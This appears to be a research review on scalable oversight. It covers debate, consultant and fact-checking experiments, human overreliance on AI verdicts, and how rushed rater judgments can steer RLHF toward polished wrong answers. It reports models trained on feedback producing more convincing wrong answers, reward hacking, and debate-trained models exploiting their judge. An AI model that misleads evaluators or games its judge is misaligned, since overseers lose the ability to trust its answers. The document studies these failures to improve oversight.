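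In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges did much better on questions from the same collection. They never saw the stories. Two AI debaters argued over each answer, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help. They had four weeks to judge 47 questions.

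The difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because Khan and colleagues also selected their judges for agreement and good explanations, used AI debaters instead of human writers, and verified the quotations. Their analysis of mistakes suggests that time was no longer the main problem. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence, which more time might have prevented.

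### One advocate or two

In these experiments, the single AI adviser, called a consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared consultants with debates on claims about COVID-19. The 68 judges answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then spent about 11 minutes with one consultant or two debaters and answered again. In the table below, the separate rows for right and wrong consultants combine the paper's subgroups.

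| What judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| A consultant, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| A consultant arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| A consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A judge with one consultant is in much the same position as a reviewer with one recommendation. Overreliance was about 63%, although only 39% of the judges initially held the wrong view. The average of 60% doesn't show this because consultants who were right helped about as much as those who were wrong hurt.

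The comparison depends on the consultant being wrong so often. At the rates in the table, hearing one consultant becomes more accurate than a debate once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. But beyond that point, accepting the consultant's answer without a human judge would be even more accurate. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right only 79% of the time. Judges might trust a more reliable consultant more, but on these figures, a judge with one consultant is not clearly the best arrangement at any level of reliability.

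Some of the benefit of debate comes simply from seeing arguments for both answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was right on 56.7% of hard questions after reading one consultant's argument, 62.0% after reading arguments from a separate consultant for each answer, and 65.7% after reading a debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about obscure technologies and made sure that about half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing from a consultant. About half of the rise could have come from people losing faith in their first answer and guessing, which would have brought accuracy to 50%. The 57.6% corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, and people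 who were guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Judges in both experiments also rated their confidence, which recovers some of the information that a two-way choice loses. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, with 94% accuracy. The rest must have been about 77% accurate, but training on the choices alone would give both groups the same weight. Confidence was less useful in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the same cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A cut-off of 85% raised it only to 75% and discarded almost three-quarters of the judgments.

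Judges who know little about a subject may be especially easy to mislead. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models persuaded unsure people of false claims as easily as true ones. The models were relatively less persuasive with false claims only when people were already confident of the truth. Scalable oversight is meant for questions where few judges have that confidence.

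### Verdicts, evidence and critiques

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, compared nine kinds of help for people checking facts. Raters judged sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Each group saw a different selection of an AI fact-checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters did better, with 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. The researchers therefore focused on these sentences.

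Showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict worked best. When the hidden verdict was right, these raters were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

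Showing raters only the AI's verdict and confidence also led to overreliance. Showing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy, but the two groups may not have differed significantly from each other, so this doesn't show that the confidence number caused the overreliance. A short debate, with one AI output arguing for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed, and raters may have ignored it.

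Using the AI's answer when it was confident, and otherwise a vote of raters who had evidence, gave 91.3% accuracy, which was higher than the AI's alone. But in a later round, the evidence didn't help more practised raters, and the full output, with the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without assistance.

The answer format limits what this experiment shows about doubt. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it and the researchers scored it as wrong, even when a rater correctly saw that the evidence was inconclusive. The researchers also merged "Disputed" and "Unsupported" with "Inaccurate".

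Two experiments from 2026 show how hard it is to help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was uncertain.

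Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions from eight datasets, such as whether an AI was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. On the questions that one AI model got wrong, unaided panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time, and panels who saw three likely answers from that model were right 20.6% of the time. A second kind of help, in which a different AI split the question into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar result (36.2% without it and 21.8% with it). On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 89.7% without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. The groups may have differed in other ways, so Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences.

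Giving people more options didn't prevent overreliance. The three answers appeared in random order with no confidence shown, but when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Choosing at random would have been right at least 33% of the time. The wrong answer presumably looked convincing to people for the same reasons the model rated it likely.

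Critiques have had similar results. OpenAI's CriticGPT is a model that points out mistakes in other models' work. According to the review in *Human-AI Complementarity*, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

### When training rewards the mistake

Unlike an approval error, which does harm once, a judging error changes the score of every similar answer. Suppose a model can write either plain answers that are right or polished ones that are wrong, and raters prefer the polished answer in 40% of pairs when they have plenty of time but in 60% when they are rushed. By the formula above, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, in both cases. The right answer scores higher when raters have plenty of time, and the wrong one scores higher when they are rushed.

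When a person is approving actions, a rise in their error rate from 40% to 60% means 50% more errors. In training, the same rise reverses what the model learns to write. The model then produces polished wrong answers more often, so raters see more of them.

More data won't correct this, because the extra raters make the same mistake. A majority vote of three independent raters makes it worse. If each rater is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Occasional misclicks are less dangerous, because they shrink the gap but it still favours the right answer.

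Wen and colleagues reported that a model's wrong answers became more convincing to evaluators, who had three or ten minutes to judge them, after the model was trained on a stand-in for human approval. The stand-in wasn't based on those timed judgments, so the experiment can't show that the time limit caused the problem.

The result itself is also in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all, so the model being trained could only learn to sound right. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests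 with people. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but think this experiment provides little evidence of how often it does.

Debate may reduce the problem without removing it. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, which was recent, training through debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). In the other, debate training made models better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

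### What follows only by inference

The experiments with human judges provide direct evidence that a single persuasive adviser misleads people, and that showing people an AI's verdict can make them catch fewer of its errors. They provide much less evidence about deadlines and answer formats. Apart from the pilot with 60 to 120 seconds, none varied how long people had to judge, and none compared people who could answer "can't tell" with people who couldn't.

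Experiments on AI advice suggest that hurried people tend to keep the answer already in front of them, so a short deadline should do the most harm to raters who see one AI verdict. It may do less harm to judges of a debate, who see two opposing answers. Judges who record a view before the debate, as in the experiments by Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, might keep that view when rushed.

Approval prompts are a less certain guide to how raters behave, because a developer answering prompts wants to get back to work, while judging is a rater's whole job. Still, people who approved many commands caught fewer dangerous ones, and raters who label answers for hours might tire as the simulated reviewer did in Turan's fatigue model.

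### An experiment with eight groups

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) has some of the features needed for a direct test. People reviewed court cases with or without an AI's recommendations, marked each legal requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and gave their confidence. But everyone had the same ten minutes per case, and the software marked anything unfinished as satisfied. A model trained on those answers would learn to approve whatever people hadn't had time to read.

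A better experiment would vary three features independently. Each rater would see a factual question, two AI answers, some sources and an AI judge's verdict on which answer is better.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Possible answers | A or B | A, B, both wrong, can't tell |
| AI judge's confidence | Hidden | Shown as a percentage |

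This makes eight combinations, each with its own group of raters, because people who get used to hurrying keep doing it. Four minutes is about how long the assisted raters at Google DeepMind spent on each sentence. Raters would judge 40 pairs in four sittings of ten, so that the slower groups don't also become the most tired. The software would record timeouts separately from answers.

The researchers would plant the errors across 40 pairs of answers. In 30 pairs, one answer would be right, and the AI would pick it in 20. In the other 10, both answers would be wrong. The AI's stated confidence should be well calibrated on the 30 pairs that have a right answer, with a few confident mistakes.

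The AI alone scores 67% on those 30 pairs, so any group that scores lower has made the verdicts less accurate. A ninth group that doesn't see the AI's verdicts would show how many of the AI's errors people can catch unaided. The researchers should also report overreliance and underreliance, because accuracy alone can hide both.

How raters are paid affects when they benefit from choosing "can't tell". If a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one nothing and "can't tell" 6 cents, raters earn more on average by choosing "can't tell" when their chance of being right is below 60%. If "can't tell" earned nothing, they would always do better to guess.

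People with only two buttons can't report that both answers are wrong, even if they notice. After the last sitting, everyone should judge a few new pairs in the other format. If people from the two-button groups then mark as many pairs "both wrong" as the others did, they had been noticing such pairs without being able to report them. If they mark fewer, having only two choices may have stopped them from looking for such pairs.

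About 220 people across the eight groups would be enough to detect any one feature changing overreliance from 40% to 50%, if each rater's answers are moderately similar to one another. Testing whether one feature changes another's effect by the same 10 percentage points, such as whether displayed confidence does more harm when time is short, would take about 880 people, four times as many. For comparison, Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments.

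The last step would be to train a small reward model on each group's judgments, give each model access to the sources, and test it on new pairs of answers whose correctness is known. In training, a "both wrong" judgment would lower the scores of both answers, and a "can't tell" judgment would remove the pair. Two groups could make the same number of mistakes and still produce different reward models. If the model trained on one-minute judgments scored polished wrong answers above correct ones and the model trained on four-minute judgments didn't, the hurried raters' mistakes must have been more alike.
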